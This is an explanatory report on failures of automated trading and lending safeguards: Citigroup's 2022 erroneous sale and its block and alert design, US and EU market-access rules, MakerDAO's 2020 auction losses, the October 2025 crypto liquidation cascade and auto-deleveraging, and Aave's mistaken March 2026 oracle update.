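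A second team watched for disorderly trading across the firm. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, which hid the scale of the problem. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader discovered the error by chance at 9:07, while checking whether a colleague had recorded the client's trade. A risk screen showed that the desk would lose money if European shares rose, when the trader expected it to gain. The order was not fully cancelled until 9:10:30, after several attempts. At the sale's average pace, Citigroup sold about another $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

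### Hard blocks and dismissible warnings

Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which cancelled an order and which the trader could not override, and soft blocks, which displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. At 8:56 the system opened a window with 711 messages, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. Reading all the messages at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes, longer than the sale lasted.

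The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket. The order triggered it, but the software could not calculate the total without the price feed. The message, at the bottom of the list, showed only that the figure could not be found. The software would have stopped the error at this point if it had blocked any basket whose value it could not calculate.

After the trader dismissed the warnings, a final window correctly gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. The window was short, so clutter does not explain why the trader clicked "OK". Having seen the expected digits earlier, the trader may have taken the size for granted and treated the window as a formality. The bank was relying on the person who had made the mistake to notice it.

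The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied only to individual stock orders worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders and let through the other 291, which averaged more than $670 million each. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, which stood at $4 billion in 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error, having already cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

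A $4 billion cap still allows large mistakes, since it is 69 times the $58 million sale the trader intended. An extra zero would have made the basket $580 million, which would have stayed under the new cap and triggered only a warning. Lowering the cap would catch more errors but also block more genuine trades. One way to ease this conflict is to set a low cap and have someone other than the trader check blocked orders before releasing them.

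A limit also offers little protection if the people it restricts can change it. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum trade value in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. They raised it 31 times. The traders did not know that they needed approval.

### Why people approve warnings they have not read

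In an earlier incident on the same Citigroup desk, in November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up warning that some orders would be sent with clients' price limits attached. The warning was accurate. A software update had mistakenly applied those limits to the bank's own trades, and the orders took unusually long to fill. The trader said that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that August had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. Citigroup's loss was small, but the incident showed that traders were used to closing the pop-up.

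People often stop paying attention to warnings that rarely matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose a trader receives 50 warnings a day and one a year is serious. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than 100 hours a year to catch one error. A trader who ignores them all saves that time and suffers no consequences nearly every day.

Hospitals have studied this problem more than banks have. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed research on systems that warn doctors about risky prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of these decisions may have been correct, because an alert can be technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient. A high override rate therefore suggests that a system produces too many unhelpful warnings, but it doesn't show how many warnings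 of real danger people missed.

Over-reliance on automation is a separate problem: people trust a system's output, or its lack of warnings, without checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments and found that people monitor automated systems less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not solve it. The finding fits the covering desk at Citigroup, whose staff were busy with clients' questions. The trader's trust in a single calculated figure is a similar error. Much of this research used simulated tasks such as flying an aircraft, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a bank's traders will make such mistakes.

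The most direct remedy is to show fewer warnings and put the most serious first. Firms can also require more than a click to override a warning. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance for US brokers, effective practices include having staff record why they released an order stopped by a soft block and having a supervisor review those reasons separately. This should discourage careless approvals, though a rushed employee can paste in the same reason every time. FINRA gives no figures on how many errors these practices prevent.

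### What US and EU rules require

Knight broke a US rule, Rule 15c3-5, that was less than two years old at the time. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give customers access.

Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject three kinds of order:

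- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset limit on credit or capital;
- orders that exceed suitable price or size limits, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer's trading program cannot loosen them. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

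The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers orders typed by a person as well as those generated by a program. If any electronic system is involved in executing the trade, the pre-trade checks must be automated, so a trader's approval is not enough. The rule does not cover ordinary futures contracts, such as those the mutual fund's program sold in the Flash Crash of 2010.

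The EU's standards for firms that use algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, are more specific. They have applied since January 2018 and form part of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. The UK kept them when it left the EU. The FCA's summary of the MiFID II duties includes limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages sent, real-time monitoring, and a kill function that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders.

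RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to issue alerts within five seconds of an event. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut down until a designated employee restarts it. If a firm's limits block an order, the firm can release it only in exceptional cases, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorized it.

Both errors can be used to test the requirements of RTS 6, although it did not exist in 2012 and would not have applied to Knight's US business.

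| Safeguard | US Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits on each order | Required | Required | Little use against millions of small orders | Blocked $248 billion, but set too high to stop the rest |
| Limit on total exposure | Required | Required | Not connected to order entry | No hard block on the basket's total value |
| Limit on messages or repeated orders | Must reject apparent duplicates | Required | Missing, and would have addressed the fault directly | Suspended many of the orders |
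| Real-time alerts | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Required within five seconds | No automatic alert about the growing position | Issued within seconds, but staff did not act |
| Kill function | Not named | Required | No procedure for deciding when to disconnect | Trader cancelled by hand after several attempts |

Automatic limits stopped nearly all of Citigroup's mistaken order. The alerts were almost as fast but achieved nothing, because nobody who received them connected them to the falling market. A kill function likewise helps only if someone recognizes the problem and is willing to use it.

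Both sets of rules let firms choose their own limits, so a firm can comply on paper with limits too loose to matter. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes another firm whose limits were, in the SEC's words, "so high that it rendered them ineffective". That firm's mistaken orders disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, starting within months of Knight's loss of control. FINRA still reports that some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, and that some change them during the day without adequate approval procedures. FINRA's recommendation that temporary changes revert to their earlier values would have dealt with Citigroup's forgotten pandemic threshold.

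Citigroup's penalties were much larger than Knight's relative to their losses. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 per cent of its loss from the error, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Citigroup paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA, together more than its trading loss. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, described the PRA fine as the regulator's first under its algorithmic trading rules. The trading loss gave Knight a much stronger reason to install a working limit than the fine did. Citigroup's fines matter more as a deterrent because its loss was small for a bank of its size.

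Even a well-chosen limit can stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers switched off a check in an order router because another system already performed it. A software bug also disabled the router's separate check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the router sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and more than a million in half an hour. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled check would have produced it, and the exchange discovered the problem. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, and said that sending test trades through the whole chain could have exposed such gaps.

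## Forced sales of crypto collateral in March 2020 and October 2025

Crypto lenders and exchanges rely on forced sales to protect themselves when prices fall, whereas nobody at Knight or Citigroup wanted the orders that the software sent. On 12 March 2020 the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, fell by 43 per cent, and the lending system MakerDAO sold some of its borrowers' collateral for almost nothing. On 10 October 2025 exchanges liquidated at least $19 billion of positions, and some also closed the positions of traders who had bet correctly on a fall. The risk signals were mostly true in both cases, but much of the avoidable harm came from the prices the software used or accepted.

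### How a liquidation works

Crypto lenders usually don't know who their borrowers are, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. MakerDAO, which has since become Sky, lends Dai, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. According to MakerDAO's *The Maker Protocol’s Liquidations System Upgrade 1.2 Is Live* (2020), borrowers who used ether had to keep collateral worth at least 150 per cent of their debt. If a borrower fell below that level, the collateral could be sold to repay the debt, with a 13 per cent penalty.

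Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether at a price of $200 and borrows 1,200 Dai. The collateral is worth $2,000, or 167 per cent of the debt, and the loan reaches the threshold when ether falls to $180. Many lenders express the same test as a health factor, which Sadeghi and Feinstein (2026), in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, define as follows:

health factor = liquidation threshold × amount of collateral × price of collateral ÷ debt

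The liquidation threshold, two-thirds in this example, is the share of the collateral's value that counts towards covering the debt. If ether falls to $170, the health factor is about 0.94, and any value below 1 allows liquidation. The system must then raise 1,356 Dai to cover the debt and the penalty, so it sells about 8 ether at that price and returns the other 2 to the borrower.

Anyone can read the loan records on the blockchain and start a liquidation, but specialized bots start most liquidations. Sadeghi and Feinstein cite 2021 research finding that bots liquidated more than 70 per cent of eligible positions immediately. A borrower can prevent liquidation by adding collateral or repaying in time, which requires watching the price at all hours.

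### Why one forced sale leads to another

Liquidators usually resell the collateral at once. If their sales lower the price, more loans cross the threshold and the process repeats. Suppose bad news takes 10 per cent off the price, and each round of forced sales then causes a fall half as large as the one before. The price drops by another 5 per cent of its original level, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, for a total fall of 20 per cent. If each fall is four-fifths as large as the one before, the total is 50 per cent. If the falls don't shrink at all, the price keeps dropping until buyers arrive or no loans are left to liquidate.

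How quickly the rounds of forced sales shrink depends on how many loans are near their thresholds, how many buyers are available and how the lender sells the collateral. Tian and Zhu (2025), in *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi*, compared ether's price immediately before and after individual liquidations. It fell by an average of 0.054 per cent after liquidations at Aave, which sells collateral at a fixed discount, and by 0.01 per cent after those at MakerDAO, which holds auctions. These figures cover only immediate effects, so they do not measure a whole cascade.

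Tian and Zhu attribute the gap to competition between bidders. MakerDAO's buyers received an average discount of 1.8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at Aave, so MakerDAO could sell less ether to recover the same debt. In their model, however, auctions deepen a price fall more than fixed discounts do when bidding is expensive.

### MakerDAO's auctions on 12 March 2020

In 2020 MakerDAO auctioned ether in lots of up to 50 ETH, and bots known as keepers bid for them in Dai. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) explains that once a bid covered the debt and penalty, keepers competed by accepting less ether for that sum, and the borrower got the remaining ether back. The auctions had no minimum price, so if only one keeper took part, it could win with a bid of almost nothing.

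*Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the system worked well most of the time but struggled under stress. On 12 March 2020, thousands of people tried to move coins, repay loans or add collateral at once. Space in each Ethereum block is limited, so users competed by offering higher transaction fees. According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, the average fee rose more than sixfold that day. Keepers that offered their usual fee had their bids stuck in a queue while the auctions expired.

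MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that only about four keepers were active. One, run by the Maker Foundation, had technical problems for several hours, and another ran out of Dai. The other two submitted bids near zero. The system started 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 loans. ForkLog reported that the research company Whiterabbit counted 1,462 auctions that ended in near-zero bids. Buyers obtained more than $8 million of ether in these auctions.

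The example loan shows who bore these losses.

| | Ether sells for $170 | Ether sells for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower gets back | About 2 ether, worth $344 | Nothing |
| System receives | 1,356 Dai | Nothing, leaving 1,200 Dai without collateral |
| Buyer's gain | Little or nothing | 10 ether, worth $1,700 |

In both cases the borrower keeps the 1,200 Dai but loses whatever the collateral was worth beyond the debt. Glassnode reported that the borrower with the largest liquidated loan lost about 35,000 ether, then worth roughly $4 million.

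The system ended up more than 5.4 million Dai short. To cover the shortfall, MakerDAO created and sold new units of MKR, the token whose holders vote on its rules. The new units reduced the value of existing holdings, so MKR holders bore the loss. In September 2020 they voted against compensating the borrowers as well. Compensation would have added to their losses.

A shortage of Dai made the crisis worse. Keepers needed Dai to bid, and borrowers needed it to repay their loans, so its price rose as high as $1.126. At that price, repaying 1,200 Dai cost about $1,350. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) compares this to a short squeeze, in which people who must buy back an asset drive up its price. A later revision of *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) reports that people reducing their loans were still paying premiums of more than 2 per cent weeks after the crash.

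### The cost of a delayed price

MakerDAO delays using new prices from its oracle. MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)* explains that a smart contract stores the current price and the one that will replace it. Once an hour, anyone can make the contract adopt the waiting price and read a new one. If an attacker makes the oracle report that ether is worth zero, the delay gives people time to stop the feed before the system liquidates every loan. It also gives borrowers time to add collateral.

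The protective delay can be much shorter than an hour because the contract allows an update each clock hour, regardless of when the last one occurred. If congestion holds up an update until 1:59, someone can trigger the next at 2:00, and a false price read at 1:59 takes effect a minute later. The designers accepted this risk so that people would know exactly when to check for false prices.

The delay makes loans look safer than they are during a real fall in prices. The price in use is normally between one and two hours old, according to MakerDAO's *Liquidation 2.0 Module*. Collateral worth 150 per cent of a loan can lose a third of its value before it no longer covers the debt, or about a quarter if the sale must also cover the penalty. A delay of up to two hours is therefore tolerable as long as the price does not fall further than that before the auction ends. A lender that uses older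 prices has to demand more collateral from borrowers, even when nobody attacks the oracle.

On 12 March congestion delayed MakerDAO's oracle beyond its planned delay. Glassnode found that the oracle reported $166 when ether was trading at around $130. The old price gave some borrowers time to save their loans, but the reported price then dropped by more than 20 per cent in a single update. A loan with collateral worth 180 per cent of the debt fell immediately to 141 per cent, below the 150 per cent liquidation threshold. Software set to repay part of the loan at 170 per cent had no chance to act first. The drop also made many loans eligible for liquidation at once, when keepers were already struggling to bid. Some liquidations went ahead even after ether had recovered, because the oracle was also slow to register the rise.

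### What MakerDAO changed

MakerDAO changed its auctions within days and replaced them in 2021.

| Feature | On 12 March 2020 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each lot | Up to 50 ether | Up to 500 ether, then any part of a loan's collateral |
| Auction method | Bids rise from any starting amount | Six-hour auctions in 2020; in 2021, a falling price and immediate sale |
| Limit on collateral at auction | None in use | A total limit from August 2020, with a separate limit for each type of collateral in 2021 |
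| Wait before voted changes take effect | 24 hours | A vote to cut it to 4 hours in March 2020; a proposal to raise it from 12 to 72 in October |
| Fast power to halt liquidations | Not active | Put to a vote in March 2020, proposed for removal in October, included again in 2021 |

The new auctions start above the oracle price, and the price falls until someone buys. In an example from the documentation, collateral with an oracle price of $1,000 starts at $1,200, and the auction must restart if the price drops below $720. *StableSims* (2022) notes that this prevents a sale too far from the market price. Buyers can also use a flash loan, which they take out and repay within one transaction, so keepers no longer need their own Dai.

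However, the minimum makes the oracle's delay more important. If ether's market price has fallen to $700 while the oracle still reports $1,000, buyers won't pay the $720 minimum. The auction has to keep restarting until the oracle catches up, and the collateral may lose more value in the meantime.

Under the old method, the limit on collateral at auction slowed liquidations because each auction took time. MakerDAO's *Global Liquidation Limit* explains that the limit no longer controls the rate of liquidations, since a nearly instant sale immediately makes room for the next one. The system can therefore clear bad loans quickly, but it can also put a lot of ether on the market in a short time.

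A MakerDAO notice dated 15 March, *Executive Vote* (2020), proposed activating a module that could freeze liquidations. Seven months later, another MakerDAO notice, *Executive Vote* (2020), proposed removing the powers to quickly freeze liquidations and price feeds. An attacker could borrow enough MKR through a flash loan to win a vote and then misuse those powers. A 72-hour wait would give people time to respond to such an attack, but a legitimate halt would then come too late in a crash that lasts a few hours.

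The 2021 system restored a fast circuit breaker with four settings, ranging from normal operation to a complete stop. The intermediate settings block new liquidations but let buyers finish existing auctions. Voters set how far a price must drop before the breaker can be used. MakerDAO's *Breaker Price Tolerance* warns that a poorly chosen threshold can lead to substantial bad debt, because a pause during a real fall leaves the system holding collateral that is losing value. Sky has since written ready-made instructions for stopping price feeds and auctions, and the security firm ChainSecurity reviewed them in 2025.

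### What the October 2025 total measures

Most of the liquidations on 10 October 2025 involved perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. Exchanges let traders take positions many times larger than their collateral. A trader who puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of futures loses the full $1,000 if the price falls 10 per cent, so the exchange tries to close the position slightly before the price falls that far.

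The October 2025 fall in crypto prices followed President Trump's threat of an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the fall to 20:50 UTC and classes it as a shock from outside the market. The paper bases this classification on the pattern of prices, but acknowledges that it is not clear-cut, because a cascade after tariff news in April 2025 had the opposite pattern.

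CoinGlass, which collects data from exchanges, put the day's liquidations at about $19 billion. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) calls this the largest single-day liquidation volume in crypto history, in dollars. The figure measures the positions that exchanges closed, and traders lost much less. If their positions had been ten times their collateral, for example, they would have put up $1.9 billion.

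The total is also probably too low. Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one liquidation per contract per second in its live feed, so the feed misses most liquidations in a crash. In CoinGlass's figures, about $10 billion came from Hyperliquid, a partly decentralized exchange with public records, and only about $2.4 billion from Binance, even though decentralized exchanges together handled only a little over 8 per cent of trading in perpetual futures in 2025 (Chitra, *Autodeleveraging*, 2026). Researchers cannot easily fill the gap afterwards because Binance has stopped publishing its files of individual liquidations (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026).

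### Binance's price for USDe

Some of the liquidations at Binance resulted from a misleading price. Traders there could use USDe, a cryptocurrency designed to stay close to one dollar, as collateral, and Binance valued it using the price in its own order book. On 10 October 2025, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on Curve, a large decentralized exchange. Binance would then have valued 10,000 USDe of collateral at about $6,500, so its software could liquidate positions that the same collateral would have covered at Curve's price.

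Binance paid about $283 million to users affected because they held USDe or either of two other tokens as collateral. It also said it would include the tokens' redemption value in its price calculations. This form of corroboration would have helped because the redemption value does not depend on how many buyers are on Binance at a given moment.

*Where does the criticality live?* describes the whole October event as a "collateral-depeg cascade", one driven by collateral that lost its fixed value. Binance disputes that the token, USDe, caused the crash. By its account, the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, and USDe's severe fall began after 21:36. Binance has an interest in this version, but Hyperliquid's public records also show that forced closures were most intense between 21:16 and 21:27. The faulty price therefore seems to have added a second round of liquidations after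 the main fall.

### How auto-deleveraging works

An exchange cannot always close a losing position in time. If the price falls 12 per cent before the exchange can sell the $10,000 position in the earlier example, the trader has lost $1,200 but posted only $1,000 as collateral. The exchange normally covers the missing $200 from an insurance fund. If the fund runs short, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes the position of a solvent trader on the other side of the market.

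Suppose another trader had bet on a fall by selling $10,000 of futures at the same starting price. The market price is now $8,800, but the exchange closes this short position at $9,000, the level at which the losing trader's collateral runs out. The short seller makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the $200 difference covers the shortfall. If the market then falls further, the short seller also misses that gain. But if it recovers to $9,500, the short seller is $500 better off than if the position had stayed open.

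Some short positions are hedges, like the mutual fund's futures sales in 2010. Closing a hedge leaves the trader exposed to any further fall in the price of the coins they still own.

Binance and Hyperliquid choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage, which is the size of the position relative to the collateral behind it. They close the positions with the highest scores first. For example, if one trader has a 50 per cent profit and leverage of 2, and another has an 8 per cent profit and leverage of 10, their scores are 1.0 and 0.8. The exchange would close the first trader's position before the second's, even though the second trader is closer to insolvency.

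Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, counted $2.103 billion of closures on Hyperliquid between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, examined the first five minutes of that period. The three largest waves of closures in those minutes began within 61 seconds of one another and totalled about $657 million. By then bitcoin, ether and solana were roughly 10 to 20 per cent below their average price earlier in the day, and several smaller coins had lost more than half their value.

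### Whether Hyperliquid closed too much

Chitra, who works at the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, argues that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. He estimates the amount needed by comparing the price at which each failed position would have sold in the market with the price at which its collateral ran out. The excess is about 2 per cent of the value of the positions Hyperliquid closed, but a small number of traders may have borne much of it.

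Critics objected that an exchange cannot know the market price of a sale before making it. Chitra and colleagues responded by separating what the exchange could have estimated at the time from what was clear only afterwards. They still found an excess of up to $51.7 million, which the best alternative rule they tested would have reduced to about $3 million. Their test replays that day's records, so it cannot show how traders would have behaved under a different rule.

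Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, defended the closures by saying that the exchange had kept running without bad debt and that users had gained overall because it closed their short positions at favourable prices. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis of blockchain records that partly supports him. It found that the closures were profitable in hindsight because they happened near the low, although results varied between traders. Profit in hindsight is a weak defence of the rule, since nobody knew at 21:17 that prices would recover, and traders who were hedging had not chosen to bet on a recovery.

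Campbell and colleagues study which closures would best reduce the risk of further insolvencies, since an exchange that closes positions at a fair price takes no profit from anyone. Their preferred rule first reduces positions in the accounts with the highest leverage until their leverage matches the next highest, and continues in this way. The table below compares this rule with others, using their results for the first wave where available.

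| Rule | How it chooses | Share of removable risk removed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit × leverage, used by Hyperliquid | Works down a ranked list | 33 per cent | Often closes accounts completely, with little regard to leverage |
| Proportional, used by Drift and Paradex | Spreads the cuts across profitable traders | Not tested | Does not target the riskiest accounts |
| Levelling leverage | Cuts the most leveraged accounts first | 90 per cent | One user bears 40 per cent of the reduction |
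| Full optimization | Searches for the lowest expected loss | 100 per cent | Took about 32 hours to compute |

The percentages overstate the practical difference. Expected future losses were $538 million under Hyperliquid's actual choices, $532 million with levelling and $531 million with full optimization, a difference of little more than 1 per cent. The choice of rule therefore mattered little for the exchange's solvency and much more for who bore the burden. Chitra considers the proportional rule the fairest, but proves that no rule in his model can fully protect solvency, the exchange's revenue and fairness to traders at once.

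Chitra also suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did. That claim is harder to assess, because Binance's records are not public.

### What people could have checked

Requiring a person to approve each liquidation would probably have made both events worse. Reviewing MakerDAO's 1,200 loans at one minute each would have taken 20 hours, and in nearly every case the reviewer would only have confirmed that the collateral had lost value. On Hyperliquid, a person would barely have had time to read the first alert before the third wave began.

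Checking the terms of a sale is more useful. A bid of zero for ether trading at $130 is obviously wrong, and postponing that sale could hardly have been worse. Software can reject such a bid automatically by enforcing a minimum price. If the minimum blocks every sale, someone has to decide whether to wait, accept less or use reserves. MakerDAO's voters were poorly placed to do this on 12 March because their decisions took 24 hours to take effect.

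Chitra and colleagues argue that exchanges need to allocate losses by a rule fixed in advance. Crypto markets never close, and customers who expect to share a loss can withdraw their money while managers deliberate. When nickel prices surged in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange used its discretion to suspend trading and cancel completed trades, which Campbell and colleagues say led to legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence.

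People can do more before a crash, when an exchange sets the size of its insurance fund and its limit on leverage. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, at which an adverse price move of 0.8 per cent wipes out a trader's collateral. At 5 times, the price would have to move 20 per cent, about as far as the largest coins had fallen when Hyperliquid began closing winning positions.

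## Aave, March 2026: an automated price update that liquidated healthy loans

Aave, the largest lending system of this kind, caps how fast some of its prices can rise, whereas MakerDAO delays new prices. On 10 March 2026 an automated update set one of these caps below the true price of the collateral. Aave's software then classed sound loans as unsafe, although the market had not fallen and nobody had attacked the system. Within two minutes, liquidators took about $27 million of collateral from 34 accounts.

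### Why Aave caps the price of wstETH

The collateral was wstETH, a token issued by Lido, which stakes ether for its customers. Staking earns rewards, so the value of one wstETH in ether rises slowly, by less than 0.1 per cent a week. In March 2026 one wstETH was worth about 1.2288 ether.

A lender that relies on this exchange rate is exposed if someone inflates it. An attacker might take control of a price source, or donate assets to a token's contract so that each token appears to be worth more. The attacker could then borrow more than the collateral is really worth and never repay. To prevent this, BGD Labs, an engineering firm that worked for Aave, designed the Correlated Asset Price Oracle, or CAPO. It compares the reported rate with a ceiling and uses whichever is lower:

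maximum ratio = stored ratio + growth allowed per second × seconds since the stored timestamp

The growth allowed per second is the stored ratio times a yearly limit, divided by the number of seconds in a year. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) gives the yearly limit for wstETH as 9.68 per cent. If the stored ratio is 1.2000 and the timestamp is 30 days old, the ceiling is about 1.2095. Aave ignores any part of a reported rate above the ceiling.

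The actual rate grows much more slowly than the limit, so the gap between them widens unless someone regularly stores a newer ratio and timestamp. Chaos Labs, then Aave's main risk-management firm, calculated that if the stored values were old, an attacker could inflate the rate by as much as 9 per cent before reaching the limit. Monthly updates would keep the gap within about 0.7 per cent.

Suppose Aave lends up to 93 per cent of the collateral's value, and an attacker deposits 100 wstETH worth 122.88 ether. If the attacker inflates the rate by 9 per cent, the deposit appears to be worth 133.94 ether and the attacker can borrow 124.6 ether, more than the collateral is worth. Inflating the rate by 0.7 per cent allows a loan of only 115.1 ether, which the collateral still covers. Chaos Labs therefore proposed having software refresh the snapshots automatically, and holders of Aave's voting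 token backed the proposal in July 2025.

### The first update

The final authorization took effect on the morning of 10 March 2026. According to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), the new agent made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. LlamaRisk, Aave's second risk-management firm, was partly funded by Aave's treasury.

Chaos Labs' engine, which ran outside the blockchain, calculated the new values and published them. A smart contract called AgentHub then checked them against preset constraints and applied them. Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous account of the incident, reports that AgentHub applied the values one block (about 12 seconds) later, with no human review.

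According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the engine was meant to store a ratio of 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier, with a timestamp from that day. But the contract held a ratio of 1.1572 and allowed an increase of at most 3 per cent every three days, so the highest ratio it would accept was 1.1919. The timestamp had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned.

The contract now recorded that one wstETH had been worth 1.1919 ether a week earlier, but it had actually been worth 1.2282. A week of permitted growth added only 0.002, which put the ceiling at 1.1939. Aave used the ceiling as the price because it was below the true rate.

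The update raised the stored ratio but lowered the ceiling. The old ratio had been in place for over a year, so the formula had been adding more than a year of permitted growth to it. At 9.68 per cent, one year's growth alone would have put the old ceiling at about 1.27. The new timestamp removed nearly all of that allowance, and the 3 per cent limit prevented the ratio from rising enough to offset the loss.

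Aave's price for wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 in a single block, while its price for ether stayed the same. LlamaRisk puts the error at 2.84 per cent and Chaos Labs at about 2.85 per cent.

### What happened to a loan

All the liquidated borrowers had deposited wstETH and owed ether. They used Aave's E-Mode setting, which permits larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. Some had used the borrowed ether to buy more wstETH, which multiplies the staking rewards. A crash in ether hardly affects such a loan, because the collateral and the debt lose value together. A small safety margin can therefore be reasonable, as long as the lender uses the right exchange rate between wstETH and ether.

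Suppose a borrower has 100 wstETH and owes 114.5 ether, and assume a liquidation threshold of 95 per cent. The health factor, which must stay above 1, changes as follows:

- at the true rate, 0.95 × 122.88 ÷ 114.5 = 1.02;
- at the capped rate, 0.95 × 119.39 ÷ 114.5 = 0.99.

The loan can now be liquidated, although the collateral is still worth 8.38 ether more than the debt. A liquidator who repays 50 ether of the debt receives wstETH worth 50 ether at the capped rate, plus a 1 per cent bonus. That comes to 42.30 wstETH, which the liquidator can sell for about 51.98 ether. Of the 1.98 ether profit, 0.50 is the normal bonus and 1.48 comes from the wrong price.

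Any E-Mode loan of this kind with a health factor below about 1.03 was at risk. The first liquidations happened in the same block as the update, and 47 happened within two minutes. LlamaRisk found that every liquidated borrower had a health factor above 1 in the previous block.

LlamaRisk noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes and alerted the other firms. Chaos Labs confirmed at 13:13 that it had paused all its automated updates, and at 14:11 that it had found the cause. In the meantime, Aave's managers cut the wstETH borrowing limit to one token in each of the two affected markets, which stopped people from borrowing more of the token while Aave was undervaluing it. The correct price returned at 15:54, more than four hours after the error. The liquidations had ended by 11:48, so even a repair within an hour would not have saved any of the 34 accounts.

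### How a rate limit contributed

The 3 per cent limit was meant to stop a compromised operator from suddenly raising the stored ratio and letting an inflated price through. In this case it made the error larger. Chaos Labs' 2025 proposal had suggested a limit of 5 per cent every 14 days. The table applies the same seven-day timestamp and one week of growth to each version.

| Limit on each increase | Ratio stored | Ceiling | Compared with the true rate | Health factor of the example loan |
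|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent, as in force | 1.1919 | 1.1939 | 2.8 per cent below | 0.99, liquidated |
| 5 per cent, as proposed in 2025 | 1.2151 | 1.2171 | 1.0 per cent below | 1.01 |
| None | 1.2282 | 1.2303 | 0.1 per cent above | 1.02 |

Removing the limit would have avoided this loss but left Aave open to the attack that the limit was designed to stop. The underlying mistake was to limit only one of two numbers that make sense only together. If the engine could not apply the full ratio, it could have left both numbers unchanged, since the old ceiling was too loose but was not harming any borrower.

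The engine could also have paired the lower ratio with an older timestamp. At growth of 9.68 per cent a year, a ratio of 1.1919 with a timestamp about four months old gives nearly the same ceiling as the intended pair. Chaos Labs later said it planned to calculate timestamps this way.

The limit would also have prevented the agent from raising the ratio again for three days, so people had to correct the settings.

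### How much the borrowers lost

Published totals for the incident range from $26 million to $27.8 million, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $26 million | Liquidation volume, rounded | Chaos Labs |
| $26.6 million | Debt that liquidators repaid | LlamaRisk |
| $27.6 million | Collateral that liquidators received | LlamaRisk |
| $27.8 million | The same collateral, 10,938 wstETH, at a slightly higher price | Rekt |

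The borrowers' actual loss was much smaller, because liquidators repaid debt in exchange for the collateral. LlamaRisk estimated the loss at $1.03 million, about three-quarters of it from the wrong price and the rest from liquidation bonuses.

Chaos Labs reported that liquidators gained about 499 ether. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) put the borrowers' loss at about 512 ether. Aave collected the difference of 13 ether as a fee taken from the bonuses. LlamaRisk's dollar figure converts to about 498 ether at that day's price, slightly less than TokenLogic's total, because LlamaRisk estimated a smaller loss from underpricing.

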